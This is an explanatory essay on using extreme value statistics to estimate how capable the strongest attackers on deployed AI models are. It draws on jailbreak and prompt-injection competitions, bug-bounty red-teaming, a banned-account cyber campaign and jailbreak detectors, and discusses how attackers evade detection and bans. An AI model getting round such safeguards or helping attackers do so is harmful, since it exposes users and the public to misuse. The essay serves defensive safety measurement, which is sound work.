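# Can extreme value statistics estimate the tail of attacks on deployed AI models?

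## What is being estimated, and the statistical terms needed

Extreme value statistics uses the few highest values in a sample to estimate how often even higher ones will occur. Hydrologists use it for floods and insurers use it for large losses, because the events that matter most in both fields have often not been observed yet.

AI developers face a similar problem. A deployed model is one that people outside the company can use, through an app or a programming interface. Some of those people attack it, meaning they try to make it do things its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to make a poison or writing malware. Nearly all of these attacks are weak. A developer may have records of many weak attacks and no catastrophic ones, and still have to decide what to expect from the strongest attacker it has not yet met.

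A record with no catastrophe is weak evidence that none will happen, because the record covers far less use than is still to come. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day. An attack technique that fails thousands of times in testing may work after a million tries in real use.

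An *attempt* is one input, or one conversation, meant to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The *attacker* is the person, group or automated system behind a set of attempts, and one attacker may use several accounts. A *safeguard* is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set: training the model to refuse, automatic classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, and cash rewards for people who report weaknesses. A *jailbreak* is an attempt that gets past the safeguards. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, a method for turning any question into an input that the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

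A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts how nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI did. Clymer and colleagues develop one to argue that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a set threshold. Much of its evidence comes from a red team, people the developer pays to attack the safeguards. The red team stands in for novices, defined as individuals with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and the argument holds only if the red team is more competent on average than those novices. That requirement is reasonable for novices, but no developer can be sure of hiring a red team more competent than the best-resourced adversary in the world. A safety case that covers rare, capable attackers therefore needs another source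 of evidence, and extrapolation from records of real attacks is one candidate.

### Three tails that are easy to confuse

The *tail* of a distribution is its far end, where rare, extreme values lie. Research on rare failures of language models covers several tails, and a figure for one is easily mistaken for a figure for another.

The output tail concerns a single fixed input. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring thousands of refusals and then a usable answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's summary, calls the chance that one fixed input produces a given harmful output its elicitation probability. Even a tiny elicitation probability can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions,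 without any jailbreak wording, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the questions that never drew a harmful answer.

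The input tail consists of the inputs most likely to draw a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. When inputs differ this much, a few of them can account for most of the risk in a large set. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 inputs, using samples of 100 to 1,000.

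Any such forecast depends on where the inputs came from. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write the inputs, and their adversaries were non-adaptive, meaning they did not use refusals to improve their next attempts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used prompts even further from real use, which they built by mapping random numbers to words. They offer the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

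The attacker tail concerns people and groups, and the quantity to estimate is how capable the strongest of them is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides something close to a record of this tail. It scores 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The average was 46.8. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks and several actors with low risk scores used more. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the model carry out one stage of an intrusion after another with little human help. A search for the single worst input could easily have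 missed this group.

Counts of attempts can also hide differences between people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents through text planted in emails, files and web pages. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. A few skilled participants appear to have had a disproportionate influence on the results, so 3.2% is a poor estimate of the typical participant's success rate and an even worse estimate of the best participant's.

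Most published measurements concern outputs or inputs. In their review of rare-event methods for language models, Eshra and colleagues list work on distributions of inputs, on repeated sampling from a fixed prompt and on models' internal representations, but none of it uses the attacker as the unit. A safety case about rare, capable adversaries needs an estimate of the attacker tail, which good estimates of the input and output tails do not provide. A capable attacker searches for inputs, keeps what works and combines it, rather than drawing inputs at random from a test set.

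### An invented record of attacks

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, 100,000 accounts on a developer's service showed adversarial activity in one month. The developer gave each account an *attack score*, the number of harmful answers the account obtained that month.

| Attack score | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 17,000 |
| 11 to 30 | 880 |
| 31 to 100 | 110 |
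| Above 100 | 10 |

The highest score was 290. The developer fears an account that passes 1,000, on the assumption that so many harmful answers could be enough to complete a dangerous project. The score is crude, since it treats all harmful answers as equal and an account is not the same as an attacker, but one can try to estimate its tail.

Without assuming a shape for that tail, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only shares of accounts above 1,000 that are higher than 3 in 100,000. If the true share were 3 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 accounts would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Thirty of the next million accounts could therefore pass 1,000 and still be consistent with the data. A tighter bound has to come from the scores below 1,000 and how quickly they become rarer as they approach 1,000.

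### Describing how a tail thins out

The *survival function*, written S(x), is the probability that a score exceeds x. In the record, 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts scored above 10, so S(10) is about 0.01. Similarly, S(30) is about 0.0012 and S(100) about 0.0001. A *quantile* is the score that a given share of accounts falls at or below. Since 99% of accounts scored 10 or less, the 99% quantile is 10, and the 99.99% quantile is 100. Jones and colleagues use upper quantiles because the value that one input in n exceeds is a reasonable forecast of the highest value among n inputs.

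A *heavy tail* is one whose survival function falls more slowly than an exponential curve. On an exponential curve, every equal step up in score cuts the number of accounts above that score by the same factor. In the invented record, 1,000 accounts exceed a score of 10 and 120 exceed 30. At that rate, about 14 would exceed 50, about two would exceed 70, and fewer than one such record in ten would contain any account above 100, but this record contains ten such accounts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses "heavy" only for tails that behave like power laws, while the broader meaning also includes the lognormal.

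In a *power law*, the count falls by a constant factor each time the score is multiplied by a given number. S(x) is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, every tenfold rise in the score divides the count by 100. That fits the 1,000 accounts above 10 and the ten above 100, and it would put one account in a million above 1,000. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, a tenfold rise would divide the count only by ten.

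In a *lognormal* distribution, the logarithm of the score has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its tail has no upper limit but eventually becomes thinner than that of any power law. A lognormal whose natural logarithm has a mean of −1.54 and a standard deviation of 1.65 also puts 1,000 accounts above 10 and ten above 100. The number of accounts above a given score then falls faster and faster, by a factor of about 630 between 100 and 1,000 and about 4,100 between 1,000 and 10,000. Roughly one account in 6.3 million would pass 1,000. The two curves therefore agree at 10 and at 100 but differ sixfold at 1,000, the level the developer fears, and about 250-fold at 10,000.

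To extrapolate beyond the data, we choose such a curve, fit it to the observations and read off values where there are none. The Netherlands has long relied on this for its coastal defences. Dutch law required the most important ones to withstand a water level that occurs on average once in 10,000 years, while the measurements covered little more than 100 years (Sterl, van den Brink and colleagues, 2009, *An ensemble study of extreme storm surge related water levels*). *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* (de Valk and van den Brink, 2025) cites an estimate of the 10,000-year level at the Hook of Holland, long used as a standard for flood protection, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.9 metres. In *The Reliability of Extreme Surge Levels*, van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh estimated the level for the port of Delfzijl 46 times, each time from 116 years of weather from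 the same climate model, and their estimates ranged from 4.5 to 17 metres. More data would narrow such a range, but extrapolation would still require a regular tail, one whose lower part is informative about its upper part. De Valk and van den Brink warn that regularity can fail where a distribution mixes subpopulations with different tails, such as rain from weather fronts and rain from convective storms.

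Sterl and colleagues add that the extrapolation works only if the background environment stays the same. Statisticians include this condition in the assumption of *independent draws from one fixed distribution*. Independence means one account's score carries no information about another's. A fixed distribution means the same survival function holds for every account, including next year's. The chance that at least one of n accounts exceeds x is then 1 − (1 − S(x))^n. For a million accounts, the chance that at least one scores above 1,000 is 63% under the power law and 15% under the lognormal.

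This assumption is common in work on floods. In *Floods*, a guide from the United States Geological Survey, every year has the same 1% chance of a "100-year flood", whatever happened the year before. Attackers fit the assumption less well. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe could watch a strategy succeed against one model and adapt it for another, so their attempts were not independent. The distribution also changed among the accounts that Guru and colleagues scored, with the share at medium risk or higher rising from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Even so, a curve fitted to the accounts banned in the first six months would have described a lower-risk group than the accounts banned in the next six.

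## Choosing what to measure and knowing what the records omit

Before fitting a curve, a developer has to decide whether one observation is an attempt, an account or an attacker. The same month of traffic can produce tails with quite different shapes depending on that choice. The developer also has to choose how to score attacks, and the score determines which observations fall in the tail.

### Attempts, accounts and attackers

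Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but even they need a counting rule. In the prompt injection contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack and read the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attacks, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4% per attempt. The paper instead divides successes by user sessions, which gives average rates from 7.0% to 17.1% depending on the kind of rule the attack broke.

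A bigger problem with attempts is that one person can make many of them. Among their successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-copies that worked in at least three scenarios. The most versatile group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant, while nine people contributed to the last. If an analyst treats each attempt as an observation, one strong attacker adds 63 observations to the tail.

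Accounts are the natural unit for a developer because service logs record them, but they may not match the people making the decisions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in building AI agents in which teams chose the strategy while the platform recorded individual accounts. The organisers had a registration form with details of each team, but developers have no such form for attackers.

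In the invented record, the ten accounts that scored above 100 obtained at least 1,199 harmful answers in total. If one attacker ran all ten, that attacker has already passed the feared level of 1,000, and a tail fitted to accounts would not show it.

The attacker is therefore the right unit for a claim about capable adversaries, but the developer has to infer which accounts belong to the same attacker from shared payment details, network addresses, working hours or wording. This can wrongly merge strangers who copied the same jailbreak, or fail to link the accounts of an attacker who took care to keep them apart. The second error worries me more for the tail than for the bulk of the data, because attackers who hide their links well are probably more capable than average. A developer can at least run the analysis with both a strict and a loose linking rule and report both results.

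### Choosing the attack score

Counting harmful answers, as in the invented record, can miss an expert who lacks only one step of a dangerous procedure and can learn it from a single answer. That expert would score 1, which would place them among the 17,000 accounts with the lowest scores above zero.

Volume also depends heavily on persistence. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The 50 participants with the most successes also accounted for about 88% of all successes. If these are largely the same people, their success rate per attempt was close to everyone else's, and they led the count because they tried more often.

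A score based on a fixed set of test requests removes some of the advantage of volume. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose inputs and outputs were screened by classifiers. Everyone had the same ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The most successful participant got answers to six of them in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

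A score of six out of ten can reflect different levels of capability, because the questions were not equally hard. If any answer with at least half the detail counts as a success, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Models also differ in how hard they are to attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other contest models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A success against a hard target is therefore much better evidence of capability, and a score that weights all successes equally loses this information. In deployment, attackers ask for what they want, so there is no common set of questions.

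Time to first success depends on when the clock starts, although it seems a more direct measure of skill. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. The median time to a first solve was 0.32 hours from when a participant first launched a task, and 13.6 hours from the start of the contest. Most of that gap reflects participants' time zones and when they were free. On a deployed service, an expert's first logged attempt may come after weeks of practice on another model, so their recorded time to success could be badly misleading.

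Many attackers also never succeed. Their time to success is *censored*, meaning that the developer knows only that it is longer than the time they spent. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, 74 of the 217 active participants solved the final task, 96 launched it without solving it and 47 never launched it. Averaging the times of the 74 solvers alone would make the task look much easier than it was.

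The severity of an attacker's best answer comes closest to what the developer fears, and an expert who needs only one answer can score highly on it. This measure is difficult to use because a person or program has to grade the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded eight attacks with three automated procedures, using 50 harmful requests and three models. For one attack, a program that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was counted 4. The researchers read 50 of the responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request. For another attack, the language model was more lenient than a trained classifier, counting 56 successes where the classifier counted none.

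Taking the best of many answers makes grading errors worse. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one failed answer in 1,000. An attacker with 20 failed attempts then has a 2% chance of a false success, and one with 2,000 has an 86% chance, so persistent but harmless attackers end up in the tail. Attackers who deliberately game the grading can have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues found that their highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the grading, for instance with long answers that collected points through volume, and that many of these answers would have had little practical use.

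A tail estimate depends on a small number of high scores, which people can check by hand. In the invented record, only 120 accounts scored above 30. Checking them would remove false successes from the tail, but it would not recover real successes that the judge had marked as failures.

Even with careful grading, severity scores on a scale from 0 to 100 depend on how its designers spaced the scale, whereas a count of answers has a natural unit. If scores follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, squaring them changes the exponent to 1 and makes the tail look much heavier, even though the attackers' behavior is the same. It is safer to tie severity to something countable, such as the number of steps in a dangerous process for which the attacker got a complete answer. I would use that as the main score and the number of answers as a second. If different attackers rank highest on the two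 scores, a single fitted tail will not describe both kinds of danger.

### Competitions, recruited testers and chat logs

Public competitions provide the largest collections of attacks with known outcomes. Programmes with recruited testers are smaller but give more control over who takes part and what they attempt. Ordinary chat logs come closest to everyday use. WildChat is one of the best-known collections of these logs. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), a study of when language models end conversations, describes it as a million conversations gathered in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

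| Source | People | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes |
| Competition, Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes |
| Competition, Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 active, of 504 registered | 2,116 task launches | 1,772 solves |
| Recruited testers, Sharma and colleagues | About 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | 113 reports, none answering all ten questions |
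| Chat logs, WildChat | Attackers not marked | 1 million conversations of all kinds | Successful attacks not marked |

A competition can only rank people up to the difficulty of its hardest task, which limits its use for estimating the tail of skill. Of the 217 active participants that Bozdemir and colleagues counted, 72 solved all 11 tasks, and the median was 10. The researchers describe skill as bimodal, with one peak of elite players and another group who solved far fewer tasks. The upper peak may be largely due to the 11-task maximum. Participants who could have solved more than 11 tasks still scored 11, so even a smooth distribution of skill would produce a peak there.

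Such a ceiling appears in the data as many tied scores at the top. It can be below full marks, as in the AssetOpsBench contest, where the leading teams all stopped at 72.73% on the public leaderboard for planning. The risk scale that Guru and colleagues applied to banned accounts has the same limitation, since a group more capable than the one behind the espionage campaign could not have scored higher. Fitting a curve to capped scores would make skill itself appear to have an upper limit. The analyst can avoid that mistake by treating a score of 11 as "at least 11", but would need harder tasks to learn how far above 11 the best participants are.

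Luck also affects which participants rank highest. Dziemian and colleagues could evaluate each attack only once per model, and a successful attack often failed when they ran it again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time. A participant with one success may therefore be no better than a participant with none. Rerunning the highest-scoring attacks several times would separate skill from luck with fairly little effort.

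The contest also made attacks easier than they usually are in deployment. Participants saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to bring about, which real attackers rarely do, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. Real attackers could still do better than the best participant, because the rules excluded attacks that unfold over several turns and a $40,000 prize pool attracts only some of the people who could do well.

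It is easier to see how people were selected when testers are recruited. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academic researchers, professional testers and newcomers. Applicants described themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of those invited had some experience, and a smaller but sizable group were full-timers. These labels are self-descriptions, and a full-time hunter of software bugs may have little experience with language models or chemistry.

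A language model helped to choose the participants by grading their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Screening for ethics is sensible when inviting people to attack a safeguard, but it selects against the people whose behaviour the developer wants to predict. Participants also had less reason to persist than real attackers. The programme paid at most $15,000 per report and counted a question as answered once the response contained half the detail of an unguarded model's response. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The programme paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour of work, and a determined group could spend far more.

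The count of 183 active participants also depends on a definition. Participants counted as active only if they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. This removes people who signed up and lost interest, but it would also remove an expert who studied the published description of the system, sent ten careful queries and triggered no block. I doubt this programme had many such people, but the same filter applied to a deployed service could remove the most interesting accounts from the log.

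The version of the safeguard under attack was also unusually strict. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. The developer cannot simply assume that a tail of scores against it would hold for a more permissive filter.

One report at first appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, through after the output classifier had flagged them. The report belongs in the tail if the claim is about the whole service, because an attacker would not care which component failed, but not if the claim is about the classifiers. With so few high scores, keeping or dropping one report can change the estimate considerably, so the developer should set the rule for which reports count before looking at the results.

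Chat logs avoid the artificial setting, but they mix attacks with everything else people do. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assumed that WildChat contained only benign conversations and used it as a source of harmless queries, while *The LLM Has Left The Chat* took working jailbreaks from the same collection. Logs collected with users' consent are also unlikely to include many serious criminals.

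The best logs for estimating the tail are the AI companies' own, but Piet and colleagues note that data privacy keeps outside researchers from testing directly on that traffic. They assembled a substitute covering February to December 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries. For part of it, they drew jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to the votes each had received. The dataset is useful for testing detectors, but the votes measure a jailbreak's popularity with the site's users, which is a poor guide to how often attackers used it or how much harm it could do.

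### Successes that leave no trace

A record of successful attacks includes only those that somebody noticed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants did not submit about 204,000 of their attempts for judging. Most of these probably failed, since participants had seen the model's responses and could win prizes by submitting successes. A successful attacker on a deployed service, by contrast, has a strong reason to keep quiet.

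Detection can also get worse without anyone changing the detector. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and ran it on the rest. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because attackers had switched to new ones. An analyst comparing the two periods might mistake part of this drop in detection for a drop in attacks. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged one benign query in 1,000. That worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones, and the researchers expect it to fail on entirely new kinds.

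The study measured these miss rates on attacks that are fairly easy to detect. It covered single-message, general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and it assumed attackers did not know about the detector. A capable attacker may spread an attack over several messages, tailor it to one purpose and test it against the detector first.

Missed accounts can badly distort a tail estimate if misses become more common as skill rises. If a detector overlooks the same share of accounts at every score, all the counts shrink by the same proportion and the estimated tail exponent stays the same. Now suppose that, in the invented record, the detector caught everyone with scores up to 100 but only half of those above. It would have missed ten accounts out of 100,000, and the true count above 100 would be 20 instead of ten. A tenfold rise in score would then divide the count by about 50 instead of 100,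 and the power law would put four accounts in a million above 1,000 instead of one.

The records don't include the accounts the detector missed, so the developer has to estimate their number in other ways. One method is to have a red team send attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many the detector flags. Another is borrowed from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. If one detector flags 900 attackers, a second flags 800 and 720 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 980 attackers, so about 20 were flagged by neither detector.

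The calculation assumes that attackers missed by one detector are no more likely to be missed by the other. Skilled attackers may well evade both, in which case 20 is too low. Using detectors that work in different ways helps somewhat. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tested whether a suspected jailbreak made a model answer other harmful questions. It missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed.

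Account bans hide successes in a different way. If a developer bans an account after 60 harmful answers, the recorded score is 60, but the attacker may have continued under another name. The true score is at least 60, so this is censoring again. It affects high scores most because high-scoring accounts attract attention. Possible signs are scores that bunch just above the level at which bans usually occur, or new accounts that resume a banned account's work within days. A developer who ignores this censoring will estimate too thin a tail, because its bans cut the highest scores short.

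### Copies and private channels

Copied attacks have the opposite effect, since they add observations but little information. Removing exact duplicates is easy, and Dziemian and colleagues did so for each combination of model and scenario. They saw no clearly right way to thin out the many attempts by participants who kept using one strategy, so they left those in. Ordinary logs contain the same kind of repetition. The collections used in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* include 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user.

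Repetition across people is harder to spot. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had shared online. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups based on how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another. An analyst could report 1,405, 803 or 131 observations. Treating all 1,405 as independent would make an estimate look much more precise than it is, but keeping only one per group leaves less data for telling a power law from a lognormal.

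If the unit is the attacker, the count should include people who copy attacks, because someone who copies a powerful jailbreak can do nearly as much damage as its inventor. However, the two are not independent draws. Copying tends to appear in the data as a sudden increase in the rate of successful attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants found attacks that worked across many scenarios. A developer whose data end just before such an increase would underestimate the next month's successful attacks, perhaps by a lot.

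Prompts that spread widely are easy to collect, while one that somebody used privately for a week would probably never appear in a public collection. Around nine in ten of the groups that Shen and colleagues found had fewer than nine prompts. Each of these small groups came from two accounts over 42 days on average, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger groups. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, and 28 remained active for more than 100 days.

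Some of this activity was already becoming harder to observe in 2023. The first version of the study by Shen and colleagues, with data up to May of that year, reported a shift from public platforms to private ones. Data for the full year showed many newer groups of prompts on websites that collect them, so the shift was not simply towards secrecy. However, some users of Discord, a messaging service with invitation-only communities, asked others not to repost their jailbreaks, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to travel from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach the public forum Reddit.

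These figures describe an early period, and today's channels may differ. The delay matters mainly to researchers who collect attacks from forums, because their newest data will lack attacks that people have not yet made public. A developer can see a privately shared jailbreak as soon as someone uses it on the service, if a detector flags it. If attacks in the developer's logs rise while public posts fall, private sharing is a plausible explanation. Both records miss attackers who have not yet used the service.

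## Testing a power law against a lognormal

A developer who has scored its attackers and linked their accounts still has to choose a curve for the tail. In the invented record, a power law and a lognormal agreed at scores of 10 and 100 but differed sixfold at 1,000. Statistical tests can help, but they are much better at ruling out a curve than at showing that it is right. With a few hundred scores in the tail, they often cannot distinguish these two curves.

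### How closely the two curves can agree

If a lognormal has a median of 1 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, one observation in 100 exceeds 33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 103. A power law through both points has a tail exponent α of ln 10 / ln(103/33), or about 2.0.

| Share of observations above the level | Level under the lognormal | Level under the power law |
|---|---|---|
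| 1 in 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 103 | 103 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 265 | 324 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | about 1,020 |
| 1 in a million | 1,249 | about 3,200 |

Between scores of 33 and 103, the two survival functions differ by at most about 7%. Among 100,000 observations, we would expect 338 above a score of 58 under the lognormal and 316 under the power law. A count of that size typically varies by about 18 by chance, so a gap of 22 is hard to detect.

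Further out, the chance of exceeding 3,200 is one in a million under the power law and about one in 27 million under the lognormal. A developer expecting ten million attackers would forecast ten above that level with the power law and probably none with the lognormal. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, warn that two curves that look the same over the range of the data can give enormously different predictions for large, rare events. Forecasts of success over many repeated attempts have the same problem.

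### Fitting the power law and testing the fit

Clauset and colleagues also set out the procedure that many researchers now use to test for a power law. Their exponent describes the probability density rather than the survival function, so it is one higher than the α used here. An exponent of 3 in their convention corresponds to α = 2.

The analyst fits the power law only above a *threshold*, because low scores rarely follow one. Scores above the threshold are *exceedances*. For each exceedance, the analyst divides the score by the threshold and takes the natural logarithm. The estimate of α is one divided by the average of these logarithms:

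α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Here n is the number of exceedances, xᵢ is the score of the i-th exceedance and x_min is the threshold. If three accounts scored 12, 15 and 40 and the threshold was 10, the values of ln(xᵢ/x_min) would be 0.18, 0.41 and 1.39. Their average is 0.66, and α is the reciprocal of that, about 1.5. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed scores most probable.

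The standard error of the estimate is roughly α/√n. If α is 2, it is 0.06 for the 1,000 accounts above 10 in the invented record and 0.63 for the ten accounts above 100. To correct for whole-number scores, Clauset and colleagues subtract one half from the lowest score in the tail before using it as x_min, so a tail that starts at 11 has an x_min of 10.5. This keeps the error to about 1% if the lowest score is at least 6. Without the correction, the lowest score would have to be about 100 for the same accuracy.

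The analyst also has to estimate the threshold from the data. A low threshold includes ordinary scores that bias the exponent, while a high one discards useful observations. Clauset and colleagues fit α using each observed score as the threshold, then keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of exceedances above that score in the data and the share that the fitted curve predicts. In the invented record, with a threshold of 10 and an α of 2, the curve puts 11.1% of the exceedances above 30 and the data have 12%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the method recovered the true threshold well when about 1,000 or more observations lay above it.

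Every data set has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is poor. The analyst therefore generates a few thousand artificial data sets to see how far data that do follow a power law would deviate from the fitted curve by chance. For the invented record, each artificial account would have a 1% chance of getting a score drawn from the fitted power law and a 99% chance of getting a score of 10 or less copied from the record. The analyst repeats the whole fit on each artificial data set, including the search for a threshold. *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2014) warns that keeping the original threshold to save time makes the result unreliable.

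The *p-value* of this goodness-of-fit test is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fitted power law than the real data do from theirs. A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of true power-law samples would fit as badly as the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial data sets are enough to estimate the p-value to within 0.01.

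The last step compares the power law with rival curves, such as the lognormal and the exponential. The *likelihood* of a curve is the probability of the observed scores under that curve. The analyst fits the power law and one rival to the same exceedances, divides the power law's likelihood by the rival's, and takes the logarithm. A positive result favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. Because the result varies from sample to sample, the analyst also estimates its standard deviation and uses it to calculate a second p-value, the chance of a result at least this far from zero if neither curve were really better.

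### Reading the two p-values

A small p-value in the goodness-of-fit test is evidence that the data do not follow the power law. A small p-value in the comparison means that the sign of the log ratio is reliable, but the analyst has to check the sign itself to learn which curve fits better. A large p-value in the comparison means that the data are not sufficient to tell which curve fits better.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Five of them show different combinations of the two p-values. The log ratios are in standard deviations, and positive values favour the power law.

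| Data | Exceedances | p-value of the fit | Log ratio against the lognormal | p-value of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.69 | Power law passes, comparison undecided |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 0.68 | −0.28 | 0.78 | Power law passes, comparison undecided |
| Telephone calls received in a day | 102,592 | 0.63 | −2.03 | 0.04 | Power law passes, lognormal does better |
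| Sizes of web downloads | 6,794 | 0.00 | 1.77 | 0.08 | Power law fails, but beats the lognormal |
| Earthquake intensities in California | 11,697 | 0.00 | −7.14 | 0.00 | Power law fails, lognormal does better |

The goodness-of-fit test alone would have misled an analyst of the telephone data, and the comparison alone would have misled an analyst of the web downloads, where the power law beat every rival but still fitted badly. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) warns that the lognormal can also win a comparison and fit badly. A developer who rejects the power law for attack data should therefore run a goodness-of-fit test on the lognormal before using it for a forecast.

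The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test in 17 of the 24 data sets, but Clauset and colleagues found it truly convincing only for the word counts. They could rule out the lognormal only for the web downloads. They write that the two curves are so close over realistic ranges that probably no test could tell them apart without an extremely large data set.

When the tests are inconclusive, one recommendation is to look for a mechanism that would favour one curve, but either curve is plausible for attackers. A lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply together, and an attacker's results may be a product of skill, time and money. Power laws can arise when success attracts further success, as it might if attackers who find one good jailbreak gain access to communities that share others. Until the data or a better theory rules one out, a forecast should show the results of both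 curves. In the worked example, reporting only the lognormal could understate the chance of a score above 3,200 by a factor of 27, and reporting only the power law could overstate it by the same factor.

### How the tests can mislead

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and many older claims of power laws rest on fitting a line to data plotted this way. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot.

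Fitting a line can also give a badly wrong exponent. For 10,000 values from a power law with an α of 1.5, maximum likelihood gave 1.50, while lines through two kinds of histogram gave 0.39 and 0.19. With an α of 0.39, a tenfold rise in score would divide the count by about 2.5 instead of 32. The stated error on that estimate was only 0.05, which gave no sign of the mistake. Lines through the survival function came much closer to 1.5.

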